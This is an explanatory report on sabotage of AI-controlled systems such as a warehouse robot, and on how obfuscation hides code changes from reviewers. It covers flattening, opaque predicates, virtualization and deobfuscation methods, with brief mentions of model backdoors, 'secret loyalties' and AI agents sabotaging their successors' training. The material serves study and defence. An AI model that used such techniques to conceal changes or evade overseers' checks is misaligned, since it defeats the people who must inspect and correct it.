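# Sabotage and Tampering in AI-Controlled Systems: Hard-to-Read Code and Its Consequences for Oversight

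## AI-controlled systems and the ways an adversary can corrupt them

In an AI-controlled system, a learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data) chooses or proposes actions that software then carries out. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and coding assistants that run commands on a user's computer. An adversary can alter what such a system does by changing its code, model, data or hardware without permission. The change may be hard to find, partly because learned models are opaque and partly because an adversary can obfuscate code, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but takes a person longer to understand. Companies also obfuscate their own products to protect them.

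*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) contrasts ordinary software with learned models. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so it mostly behaves predictably. Not even a learned model's designers can reliably predict how it will respond to a new input. An AI-controlled system contains both kinds of software, along with machinery, and an adversary can attack any of these.

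### The parts, in a warehouse robot

Take an invented robot that carries crates along aisles where people also walk. A learned planner proposes a speed many times a second. Before the proposal gets to the motors, a short function caps it at 0.5 m/s when a person is within 2 m, and at 2.0 m/s otherwise:

```
def safe_speed(proposed, person_distance):
    limit = 0.5 if person_distance <= 2.0 else 2.0
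    return min(proposed, limit)
```

At 2.0 m/s the robot covers the last two metres in one second, compared with four seconds at 0.5 m/s, and has sixteen times the kinetic energy. Real rules for driverless trucks similarly link speed to the detection of people. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, ISO 3691-4:2023 requires a truck to stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and its brakes must be able to stop it within the range of its personnel detection. A white paper from the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021), on an earlier edition, reproduces a rule that lets a truck with more than 500 mm of clearance drive at its rated speed while personnel detection is active, but at no more than 0.3 m/s while detection is muted.

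The robot's sensors include a laser scanner (lidar), which measures distances by timing reflected light. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots from the sensors up to the cloud. It describes attackers who fire timed laser pulses at the lidar to make false objects appear or real ones vanish. If a person vanishes from the scan, the function above receives a distance of, say, 6 m and returns a limit of 2.0, even though its code is unchanged. Feng and colleagues point out that fog, glare or dirt can produce the same error, so an investigator who finds the robot speeding past people does not yet know whether anybody attacked it.

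Preprocessing code converts the scanner's raw points into `person_distance`, the only number the cap uses. With a stray scale factor of 1.25 in that code, a person standing 1.7 m away would be recorded at just over 2.1 m, outside the slow zone.

The learned model, here the planner, is a large file of numerical weights. An adversary can alter the weights, replace the file, or poison the training data. A corrupted planner might output a speed of 2.0 m/s next to people, and the cap would reduce that to 0.5 m/s. But the cap limits only speed, so it would not stop the planner from delivering crates to the wrong bay or driving into a person at the permitted 0.5 m/s.

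An adversary can also corrupt the software that runs the model, which loads the weights, feeds in the inputs and passes on the output. On many robots this software includes middleware such as ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System), through which components publish messages for other components to read. Altered loading code can fetch a different weights file, and a false message can bypass the cap. Feng and colleagues describe an attack in which an unauthenticated program joins the messaging network and publishes a false speed command, causing the motor to exceed its safe operating range. This can happen even when the planner and the cap both work correctly.

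The cap itself is ordinary code. If an adversary flips the comparison, the robot crawls through empty aisles and speeds up near people, and the staff will notice within hours. A moved decimal point is much harder to notice. If the adversary changes the distance from 2.0 to 0.2, the robot behaves normally on an empty floor, and probably in most tests, but slows down only when it is almost touching someone.

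Actuators are the motors and brakes, along with the small controllers that drive them. Suppose a motor controller stores a wheel radius half the true one. A command of 0.5 m/s then turns the wheels twice as fast as it should, so the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, but the controller still computes a speed of 0.5 m/s from the wheel rotation. This would be a crude attack, because in open aisles the same change would give 4 m/s, if the motors could reach that speed. Feng and colleagues cite a more careful attack on industrial robots, CORMAND2, which alters the physical process while the monitoring data continue to look normal.

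The last component is the update channel, which delivers new versions of the model and all the software. Whoever controls it can make most of these changes to every robot in the fleet at once, through updates that the robots accept as legitimate. The changes also survive a restart.

Software agents have equivalent parts, with web pages and files in place of the laser scanner and tools in place of the motors. In Rescorla's description, a model receives a request and a list of tools, then returns a structured reply that names one of them. A program around the model, the agent wrapper, runs the tool and feeds the result back, often without notifying the user. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, observe that each tool call in such an agent relies on all the earlier stages without checking them, just as the speed cap relies on `person_distance`.

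### What a check can and cannot hold

Engineers have long put simple checks behind complicated controllers. The Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to deep learning, combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor that decides when to switch between them. The robot's cap is a simpler check that trims the controller's proposals instead of switching controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a layer limits the learned controller's authority without verifying the controller itself.

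How much protection this buys is partly a mathematical question. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, consider a gate that sits between any planner and the machine and that allows a certain set of actions at each step. Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set allowed at step t contains an unsafe action, and let η be the risk left over in the rest of the design, for instance that the fallback manoeuvre fails. Over T steps,

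P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

and the bound holds for every planner, including one that an adversary swaps in halfway through. For a defender worried about a corrupted model, that is a strong result.

Tampering is still possible if any of three conditions fails. The planner must have no route to the motors except through the gate. The gate's decision must not depend on anything the planner supplies during that step, so a robot whose planner also estimates `person_distance` would not meet this condition. Finally, the αₜ must be small. Even a 5% chance of passing an unsafe proposal is too high for a gate that tests each proposal separately. If the errors are independent, a planner that makes ten unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and with fifty the chance is 92%. A fixed rule such as the cap avoids this problem because it gives the same answer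 however often the planner tries. Its only statistical risk comes from the distance estimate.

No gate can make up for sufficiently bad sensing, though. Suppose a spoofed scan of an occupied aisle is indistinguishable from a scan of an empty one. A second theorem of Wan and colleagues implies that a gate that allows full speed in 90% of empty aisles will also allow it at least 90% of the time in the occupied one. The gate can avoid this only by limiting speed to a crawl in every aisle.

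With a good check in place, an adversary who wants the robot to hit someone at speed therefore gains little by corrupting the planner and a lot by corrupting the speed cap or its input, or by bypassing the cap. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), which catalogues ten vulnerabilities in robots and similar systems, argues that discussion of their security focuses too much on the model, because flaws in the surrounding parts can undermine safety even if the model behaves as designed.

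### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Copying the planner's weights breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the robot drives. Flooding the warehouse network until the robots stop is an attack on availability, and everyone notices within a minute. Integrity means that the system stays authentic and uncorrupted, and the moved decimal point violates it.

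In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that integrity gets too little attention, whereas companies already look after availability because outages cost revenue, and work on protecting model weights from theft has at least begun. They ask the US government for research programmes on integrity, so they have some reason to stress the neglect. Still, the argument from incentives is plausible because a corruption that nobody notices costs the company no money at first.

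Tampering is any unauthorised change to code, model, data or hardware. Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering with models by the attacker's aim. In model sabotage, the attacker degrades the model so that it becomes less capable or wastes computing power. In model subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests. The mildest form they describe is a general political slant, which evaluators can expose by asking enough questions. A backdoor is harder to detect because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The worst form, in their view, would be a "secret loyalty", where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf in all sorts of situations without a trigger. They judged that models of the time could not yet do this.

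Banerjee and Aarne apply "sabotage" and "subversion" only to models, but both terms extend easily to the whole system. Sabotage is tampering, or a deliberate flaw, meant to make a system fail or give wrong results. The definition includes deliberate flaws because an engineer authorized to edit the cap can still write it wrong on purpose. Subversion is tampering that makes a system serve the attacker while it appears to work normally. Altering the cap so that the robot injures people is sabotage. It would be subversion if someone edited the code, perhaps no more extensively, so that the robot delivered every crate on time but also sent a map of the warehouse to a competitor each night.

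Banerjee and Aarne argue that sabotage is the easier of the two to detect because benchmarks and performance monitoring pick up a degraded model. This seems right for severe damage, but it is less convincing for a planner that has become 3% slower, which a warehouse manager could blame on worn wheels, or for the decimal point in the cap, which does not reduce performance.

### The threat model as a set of questions

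A threat model, in Rescorla's definition, describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. For tampering, five questions cover the ground:

- Who is the adversary?
- What can they reach?
- What do they know?
- What do they want?
- How long do they need to stay hidden?

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones). States have the motive and the money, and fear of retaliation is one of the few things that deter them. Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, and senior ones can sometimes override the controls. The two categories overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Terrorist groups might attempt cruder attacks. Banerjee and Aarne also list misbehaving AI agents, which have picked up goals their developers did not intend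 and might, for example, interfere with the training of their successors. They thought that current models probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that to change in the near future.

They leave criminals out of the main list because, they say, ransomware and theft pay better for less skill. That may hold for frontier models, but it does not apply to a warehouse, where every idle hour costs money and ransomware and tampering can be the same thing. Feng and colleagues cite Akerbeltz, which extends ransomware from locking up data to interfering with a robot's control.

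An adversary's access determines which parts of a system they can corrupt. A visitor in the aisle can point a laser at the scanner. A technician may find an open debug port on the circuit board, and Feng and colleagues warn that an intruder could use such a port to silently change the limits on a motor. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public web and hope that a model developer collects it, but poisoning the private data used in later stages of training mostly requires an insider. Rescorla adds that a typical deployment involves parties with little reason to trust one another (the model provider, the sources of training data, the customers, outside systems), and that misbehaviour by any one of them can corrupt the whole system.

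Adversaries' knowledge of the system varies just as much. An engineer at the manufacturer knows which line of code holds the cap, while an outsider with only the compiled program has to find it first. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider who can study the filters on training data can craft poisoned data that passes them.

The last two questions belong together because an attacker's goal determines how long the tampering must stay hidden. A technician with a grudge who wants the robots to fail in the busiest week of the year has to avoid detection for a few days. An intelligence service that wants the nightly map would like to avoid it for years. The time to discovery, which is the interval between tampering and its detection, also determines how much the owner must repair. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case in which a subverted coding agent goes unnoticed for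 nine months, and its victims then have to distrust every system they updated in that time. The interval may also begin long before any harm occurs. Raghavan and Schneier note that an attacker can poison a model's training data and exploit the flaw years later.

### Two users of obfuscation

Obfuscation lengthens this interval, and both defenders and attackers use it. The robot's manufacturer may obfuscate its software so that competitors cannot easily copy it and outsiders who want to alter the cap have to search for it. A saboteur who has already moved the decimal point may obfuscate the code to hide the change from reviewers. Any reviewer with the specification can spot the 0.2 in the three-line version. If the saboteur spreads the same arithmetic over two hundred convoluted lines, the reviewer may need days to find the error, or may give up and approve the code.

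The delay caused by hard-to-read code can help either the system's owner or a saboteur. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that rewriting the code in a certain way raises the time a skilled person needs to find the distance threshold from ten minutes to three weeks. If the manufacturer replaces the software with a freshly obfuscated version every two weeks, an outside attacker's findings are out of date by the time they are complete. But if a safety inspector has one week to examine each release, the saboteur's altered cap goes into service before the inspector finds it.

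The two uses can also conflict within one company. A manufacturer that obfuscates its releases slows down attackers, but also its customers' inspectors and any accident investigator. It also makes unreadable code look normal, which helps a saboteur on its own staff hide malicious changes. Keeping the readable source and letting inspectors work from it removes much of the conflict, provided that somebody checks that the shipped program was built from that source.

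## How code is made hard to interpret

Developers usually obfuscate code with a program called an obfuscator. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), which focused on small software firms that feared rivals would copy their algorithms. Under its definition, whenever the original program finishes, the obfuscated version must also finish and give the same output. The obfuscated version may run more slowly, use more memory, or even write extra files if the user doesn't notice them. This definition is a little too loose for robots, because code that limits a robot's speed can let it hit someone if the right answer comes too late.

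The warehouse robot's cap is short enough to obfuscate by hand:

```
def safe_speed(proposed, person_distance):
    limit = 0.5 if person_distance <= 2.0 else 2.0
    return min(proposed, limit)
```

It has three lines and one branch, the choice between 0.5 and 2.0. (The function `min` makes a comparison of its own, but inside Python's library, so the counts below leave it out.)

### Removing names

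The simplest kind of obfuscation replaces the programmer's names with meaningless ones and deletes any comments:

```
def f(a, b):
    c = 0.5 if b <= 2.0 else 2.0
    return min(a, c)
```

The reader can no longer tell from the text that `b` is a distance or that the function concerns speed. But the function still has three lines, one branch and the same numbers, and someone with the robot's specification would probably recognise the cap from its 0.5 and 2.0. The name `min` also remains, because it belongs to Python's library. Library names remain in Java programs too, so Collberg and colleagues suggest that an obfuscator supply its own versions of the library routines.

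Earlier work classed the removal of names as one-way, because the stripped program keeps no record of them. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, objects that machine learning tools can now suggest meaningful names, which is mostly what a reader needs, even though they cannot guarantee to recover the original ones.

### Flattening the control flow

Readers also rely on layout. Code usually runs from top to bottom, and indentation shows which steps depend on which conditions. Control-flow flattening removes these cues. The technique goes back to *Software Tamper Resistance* (Wang, Hill and colleagues, 2000). Tigress, a free obfuscator for C programs, still uses Chenxi Wang's algorithm, according to its manual page *Flatten*.

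The recipe in *Obfuscating C++ programs via control flow flattening* starts by cutting a function into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to finish without a jump. The obfuscator puts all the blocks side by side as numbered cases, however deeply the programmer had nested them, and wraps the cases in a loop. An extra variable holds the number of the block to run next, and each block ends by setting it. Applied to the renamed cap, this gives:

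```
def f(a, b):
    s = 0
    while True:
        if s == 0:
            s = 1 if b <= 2.0 else 2
        elif s == 1:
            c = 0.5
            s = 3
        elif s == 2:
            c = 2.0
            s = 3
        else:
            return min(a, c)
```

The function now has thirteen lines and four branches: the original choice and three tests of `s`. Its outputs are the same as before:

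| Proposed speed (m/s) | Distance to person (m) | Readable | Names removed | Flattened | Blocks visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 1.8 | no reading (NaN) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0, 2, 3 |

The last column shows the flattened function's only two possible routes, 0-1-3 and 0-2-3. The first sets the limit to 0.5 and the second sets it to 2.0, under the same condition as in the readable version, so the outputs agree for all inputs, including those not in the six rows.

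In the bottom row, all three versions allow full speed when the reading is NaN ("not a number"), a value that software commonly uses for a missing measurement. This looks odd for a safety function. It happens because any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the code treats a missing reading as an empty aisle. Flattening preserves a program's behaviour, including faults like this one.

Flattening hides the order and nesting of the steps, so the layout no longer shows that `c = 0.5` and `c = 2.0` are alternatives. The blocks themselves remain, as Revay (2023) notes in *Don't Flatten Yourself*, a study of flattened malware. The block numbers remain too, and according to *Obfuscation I* (2017), teaching slides from the ISSISP summer school, an attacker can work out the successor of every block and rebuild the original structure. With four blocks, a reader can do this by hand in about a minute.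 Real tools make it more tedious. In an example from *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), a short sorting routine becomes a long chain of cases full of arbitrary constants such as 1516223301.

### Opaque predicates and bogus branches

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but which a reader, or an analysis tool, has trouble working out. Collberg and colleagues use the expression k²(k+1)² as one example. For any whole number k, either k or k+1 is even, so their product is even and its square is divisible by 4. An obfuscator could use this to add a false choice to the cap:

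```
if (k * k * (k + 1) * (k + 1)) % 4 == 0:
    c = 0.5
else:
    c = 1.7
```

The limit of 1.7 never applies, but the reader has to do some number theory to find that out. The lecture slides in the University of Arizona's *Handout 16* illustrate another variant, in which the condition can be either true or false and selects between two blocks that look different but do the same thing.

With enough of these, a reader can no longer tell which code matters. All the working code is still there, though, and anyone who runs the program can record which branches it takes. Collberg and colleagues warn against trusting such records too far, because a condition that is false in every test run may be opaque or may handle a rare but real case, such as a leap year. This matters even more when looking for a backdoor, because its trigger is also false in nearly every test, and a reviewer who deletes every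 branch that looks dead may delete the evidence of the backdoor.

Puzzles from number theory are fairly weak protection, since a theorem prover could already solve the one above in 1997. *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (1998) develops a stronger kind that relies on pointers, which are variables that hold the location of other data. The obfuscated program builds two separate linked structures and repeatedly moves pointer `g` within one and pointer `h` within the other, so the test `g == h` is always false. To prove this from the code alone, a tool must show that the two pointers can never refer to the same object, and no algorithm can answer such questions for all programs.

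### Encoding data and arithmetic

Obfuscators can also store values in unnatural ways. Collberg and colleagues, for example, store a number i as 8i + 3. If the robot's software stored distances this way, the test `b <= 2.0` would become `b <= 19`. The sabotaged threshold of 0.2 m would become 4.6, and a reviewer who doesn't know the encoding would have no reason to find 4.6 more suspicious than 19.

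Other encodings split one value into several or merge several into one. A yes/no variable can become two numbers that mean "yes" when they differ. "Yes" can then be stored in more than one way, and the same logical step can take different forms across the program. Two 32-bit numbers can share one 64-bit variable. A text string, from which a reverse engineer can often learn a lot, can be replaced by a small routine that produces it when the program runs.

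An obfuscator can also rewrite arithmetic. For whole numbers, x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), where XOR and AND act on the binary digits. With 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. Specialists call such formulas mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions, and an obfuscator can nest them until a simple sum fills a page. However, De Sutter points out that if the variables in such an expression are constant, an ordinary compiler may simplify away part of the obfuscation.

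Once a program's values are encoded, a reader cannot search for known constants or read stored values directly. The sequence of steps is still visible, and the program must decode values before passing them to anything outside it. For example, a motor controller takes a speed in metres per second, so code that hides a speed cap must eventually output a speed in that unit.

### Translation for a private virtual machine

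The most drastic of these techniques replaces the instructions themselves. Collberg and colleagues call it table interpretation, and later writers usually call it virtualization. The obfuscator creates a new instruction set, translates part of the program into it, and ships the translated code with an interpreter that runs it. The cap would then be a list of numbers in which, say, 31 means "fetch the distance" and 7 means "compare". According to *Hiding in the Particles* (2020), the obfuscator generates the instruction set at random, so what an analyst learns about one product may be of little use on the next.

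A decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code, is built for a standard instruction set. Given a virtualized program, it recovers only the interpreter, a loop that fetches a number, looks up the operation it stands for and performs that operation. It doesn't recover the program's own logic, which is stored as data in a private instruction set. But an analyst can still read the interpreter, which must be in ordinary instructions for the computer to run it and which defines every private instruction. The analyst can also observe the program's inputs and outputs.

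Developers often combine techniques. In the flattened cap, lines like `s = 3` reveal which block comes next, so Tigress can hide the value of `s` behind opaque predicates. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes this combination as significantly more complex than either technique alone.

### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

To compare all these techniques, Collberg and colleagues proposed three criteria in 1997:

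- **Potency** is how much harder the obfuscation makes the code for a person to understand.
- **Resilience** is how well it withstands an automatic deobfuscator, a tool that tries to recover readable code. It depends on how long a programmer needs to build such a tool and on how much time and memory the tool then uses.
- **Cost** is the extra running time and memory, on a scale from "free" (a fixed amount of extra work) to "dear" (exponentially more).

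In 1998 they added **stealth**, which is how well the obfuscated code blends in with the code around it. Some of their ratings from 1997 show how differently techniques can score:

| Technique | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing comments | high | one-way | free |
| Scrambling names | medium | one-way | free |
| Reordering statements | low | one-way | free |
| Merging two variables into one | low | weak | free |
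| Private virtual machine | high | strong | costly |

They arrived at these ratings by argument, without testing readers. Flattening is missing because it came later.

The criteria conflict. Adding a hundred tests such as `if 5 == 2` increases potency, at least in theory, but any compiler can remove them, so their resilience is close to zero. A test of whether a 512-bit number is prime may defeat automatic tools, but in most programs it will stick out "like a sore thumb", as Collberg and colleagues put it. A virtual machine has high potency and resilience but slows the code by roughly a factor of ten for each level of interpretation. Suppose the robot's cap takes 0.05 ms to run and its controller has 5 ms for each cycle (both numbers are invented). With two levels of interpretation, the cap would take 5 ms, which is the entire cycle.

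Their design for an obfuscator makes the trade-off explicit. For each piece of code, it picks the technique with the highest value of

(ω₁ × potency + ω₂ × resilience + ω₃ × appropriateness) / cost

where the ω's are weights and appropriateness measures how similar the added code is to what is already there. So stealth was part of the 1997 design before it became a criterion. The pointer predicates were an attempt to satisfy three demands at once. They are cheap and hard to analyse, and in a Java program full of pointer comparisons one more attracts no attention.

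How much weight each criterion deserves depends on who is obfuscating the code. A manufacturer that openly obfuscates its whole product can ignore stealth, because everyone knows the code is obfuscated. For a saboteur whose change will be reviewed by a colleague, stealth probably matters most, because a flattened function in an otherwise tidy file would make the reviewer suspicious.

De Sutter argues that the split between potency (against people) and resilience (against tools) is artificial, because reverse engineers use interactive tools and nobody studies raw binary by hand. The criteria also don't account for what the code's reader is trying to do. An attacker who wants to change the robot's threshold only has to find one number, while a safety inspector has to check every path through the function, so the same obfuscation may well burden the inspector more. De Sutter proposes eight criteria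 instead: relevance, effectiveness, robustness, concealment, stubbornness, sensitivity, predictability and cost.

### Why line counts stand in for human confusion

Potency is about people, and measuring it properly means giving people code and timing them. That is slow and expensive, and an obfuscator choosing among many combinations of techniques cannot wait for it. Collberg and colleagues therefore borrowed measures from software engineering, where managers use them to spot code that will be hard to maintain. These count things such as operators, branches and levels of nesting. If E(P) is the complexity of the original program and E(P′) that of the obfuscated one, then

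potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

and anything above zero counts as potent.

The comparison below includes a one-line version of the speed cap, `def f(a,b):return min(a,.5 if b<=2 else 2.)`, which gives the same outputs as the other versions.

| Version | Lines | Branches | Potency by lines | Potency by branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 3 | 1 | | |
| Names removed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattened | 13 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
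| One line | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |

Removing the names scores zero, although the authors rated that technique as medium. Measured by line count, the cramped one-line version counts as easier to read than the original. The authors noticed a similar anomaly with data, where turning a two-dimensional table into a plain list lowers the complexity score but removes structure that the reader needed.

Compiled programs are also harder to measure because different disassemblers (tools that translate machine code into readable instructions) may reconstruct different functions and branches from the same program. De Sutter asks which version one should measure, and there is no agreed answer. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation*, add that the complexity measures were designed for developers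 and that earlier research had never related them to attackers' tasks. They ran an experiment with students partly to fill that gap. Until there are more such results, a high complexity score is a reason to suspect that code is hard to read, but a low score is almost no evidence either way.

### Honest code that is hard to read, and readable code that is wrong

The one-line cap is an example of minification. Web developers minify code by shortening names and deleting spaces and comments so that pages load faster. The reader loses much the same information as when an obfuscator removes names, even if nobody intended to make the code hard to read. A formatting tool can quickly restore the layout, but not the names.

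A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and the version that companies distribute usually lacks the comments and most of the names. To make programs faster, compilers also copy small functions into the places that use them and repeat the bodies of loops. Collberg and colleagues list both operations among their obfuscating transformations, so finding them in a program doesn't show that anyone wanted to hide something. Deliberate obfuscation can remove more than ordinary compilation does, as with the sorting routine in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*. After ordinary compilation and decompilation, the function is named `sub_1189` and its inputs are named `a1` and `a2`, but a recognisable loop remains. After flattening, instruction substitution and the addition of bogus branches, the loop is gone too.

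Unreadable code is thus weak evidence of bad intent, and readable code is weak evidence of good intent. The readable cap contains the fault from the bottom row of the first table, where a missing distance reading lets the robot go at full speed. Turning the comparison round repairs it:

```
limit = 2.0 if person_distance > 2.0 else 0.5
```

The two versions agree for every actual distance, but this one returns 0.5 if the reading is missing. Both have clear names, one branch and the same length, so every complexity measure rates them equal, and a deobfuscator has nothing to undo in either. The cap also fails if a negative speed means reversing, because the planner can propose −3.0 m/s with a person right behind the robot, and `min(-3.0, 0.5)` lets it through.

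An engineer could write either fault by accident or on purpose, and the three lines would be identical. A deliberate fault would be sabotage without obfuscation, and the clear names would help hide it because a reviewer who reads `safe_speed` expects the function to be safe. To find the faults, the reviewer has to know what the laser scanner reports when it fails and whether the robot can reverse, and the code doesn't include this information.

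## Why obfuscation delays attackers and seldom stops them

Whoever buys the warehouse robot also receives its software, including the obfuscated speed cap. Specialists use the term man-at-the-end attacker for someone in this position, who has a copy of the program and can run, inspect and change it at leisure. The robot's processor must be able to run the code, however convoluted it is, so the attacker can run it too and study what happens.

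### Running the code

Dynamic analysis means learning about a program by running it. The simplest form ignores the code. Suppose an attacker feeds the obfuscated cap a proposed speed of 3 m/s and varies the distance. The cap returns 0.5 at 0 m and 2.0 at 10 m, so the threshold lies between those distances. A call at 5 m also returns 2.0, which halves the range, and after ten such calls the range is less than 1 cm wide. This works equally well on the three-line version and on one translated for a private virtual machine, and it would reveal a saboteur's threshold of 0.2 m as easily as the intended 2.0 m. However, it assumes there is only one threshold, and an attacker who hasn't read the code can't be sure of that.

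An attacker can also record each step of a run, which reveals the order in which the blocks of the speed cap's flattened code execute. But dynamic analysis covers only the inputs somebody tries. Suppose a backdoor lifts the speed cap when one particular 64-bit number arrives over the network. At a million tries per second, testing every such number would take about 585,000 years.

Programs can also be written to resist observation. A debugger often pauses a program by writing a special instruction, called a breakpoint, into its code. *Bradley hash and decrypt Gauss* (2012), a history of such protections by the French security company Quarkslab, describes a design by the engineer Nate Lawson in which each stage of the program checks its own code by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all, and then decrypts the next stage. A breakpoint changes the hash,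 so the program cannot reach the next stage. An attacker can avoid this check by running the program on a simulated computer and observing it from outside, but must first build or adapt the simulator.

### Solving for the inputs

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers. The tool calls the proposed speed *a* and the distance *b* and follows every route that the code allows, noting the conditions along the way. For the flattened cap it finds two routes:

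- if b ≤ 2.0, the result is min(a, 0.5)
- otherwise, the result is min(a, 2.0)

This is the original function. The variable `s`, which held the block numbers, has disappeared because its value depended only on known values. Much of a private virtual machine disappears for the same reason. Fetching the number 31 and looking up its meaning involve only fixed values, so the tool can calculate those steps in advance and keep only the operations that use *a* or *b*.

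The tool passes the conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver can prove that k²(k+1)² is always divisible by 4, so the tool can remove the bogus branch. An inspector can also use the solver to look for a distance that is not greater than 2.0 but for which the cap still allows 2.0 m/s. A solver that handles floating-point numbers properly would return NaN, the value for a missing sensor reading, which the readable code treats as an empty aisle. If the backdoor compares the incoming number directly with its 64-bit trigger, the solver finds the trigger almost immediately.

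Defenders can slow this down by multiplying the routes through the obfuscated code. Each independent choice that depends on the input doubles the number of routes. Thirty such choices give about a billion routes, which would take twelve days to check at a thousand per second. Forty would take 35 years. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) advocates such defences, which it calls "path-oriented protections". They hamper an inspector more than an attacker who only wants the threshold, because the inspector can rule out a backdoor only by checking every route or proving that the unchecked ones don't matter.

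The other obstacle is that solvers cannot handle some mathematics. If the backdoor stores only a hash of its trigger and compares it with the hash of each input, the solver would have to find an input that produces the stored hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

### Rebuilding the program from its answers

With program synthesis, the analyst writes a new program that behaves the same instead of deciphering the obfuscated code. *Sciduction* (2012) applies this to malware. It treats a piece of the obfuscated program as an oracle, which returns an output for every input, and searches for a short program that gives the same outputs.

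A tool that may use addition, XOR and OR can recover the disguised sum from the previous section, (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), by querying the oracle. For the inputs 4 and 3 the oracle returns 7, which fits x + y, x XOR y and x OR y. The tool then looks for an input on which these candidates give different results. For 5 and 3 they give 8, 6 and 7, and the oracle returns 8, so only the sum is left. Two queries are enough here, however deeply the formula is nested. As *Sciduction* explains, the effort depends on what the program does, not on how it is disguised.

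The method suits small pieces of code. *Sciduction* limits it to fragments that are essentially equivalent to programs without loops, and the search grows quickly as programs get longer. With two inputs and ten operations that each combine two values, there are 576,000 possible three-line programs and about 25 trillion possible six-line programs. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* lists later tools, such as Syntia and QSynth, that apply synthesis to compiled code.

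Synthesis has a more serious flaw for anyone looking for sabotage, which is that it can miss behavior triggered by a single input. Suppose a fragment adds its inputs except when x is 48,213, when it returns zero. Unless the tool happens to test 48,213, it will report a plain sum. A program rebuilt this way is a hypothesis about the original, good enough for copying an algorithm but not for certifying that the original does nothing else.

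### What no obfuscator can do

Every defence so far has been a matter of making the attacker work harder. In the 1990s nobody knew whether a cleverer obfuscator could do better and hide everything about a program except its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, define this ideal as virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O must meet three conditions:

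- The obfuscated program O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P, which rules out, for example, a doubling with every extra line.
- Whatever someone can efficiently compute from the code of O(P), someone else can efficiently compute by only asking P questions.

To make the last condition precise, let A be any efficient program that examines O(P) and outputs 0 or 1. There must then be an efficient program S that can only query P (and knows its size), such that

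|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

where |P| is the length of P, and α shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that length. This is a modest demand, since it covers only yes-or-no facts about the program. Asking that the attacker learn nothing else at all would be hopeless from the start, because the attacker always has a working copy.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator achieves even this for all programs. Their proof begins with a pair of programs that contain two long random secrets, `a` and `b`:

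```
def C(x):
    return b if x == a else 0

def D(program):
    return 1 if program(a) == b else 0
```

The program C returns `b` on input `a` and zero on every other input. The program D takes another program as input and tests whether that program returns `b` on `a`.

Someone who has the code of both C and D can run `D(C)` and get 1, however well an obfuscator has disguised the programs, because the disguised versions behave the same as the originals. If C is replaced by a program that always returns zero, D returns 0, except in the very unlikely case that `b` is zero. Someone with the code can therefore tell the two situations apart.

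A person who can only ask questions cannot tell which program is there. If `a` has 128 bits, a billion guesses have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of hitting it, and every other guess returns zero whichever program is there. Querying D doesn't help, because D needs a program as input and the questioner has only C's answers, not a program that produces them. The code therefore reveals a fact that the answers do not, so the third condition fails.

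The definition concerns one program, not two, so the proof merges them into a program with a switch: at 0 it behaves like C, and at 1 like D. Whoever holds the merged code can set the switch each way and feed the first half to the second. (A technical difficulty arises if programs have inputs of a fixed size, since the obfuscated first half may be too big to fit into the second. Barak and colleagues get round it with pseudorandom functions.)

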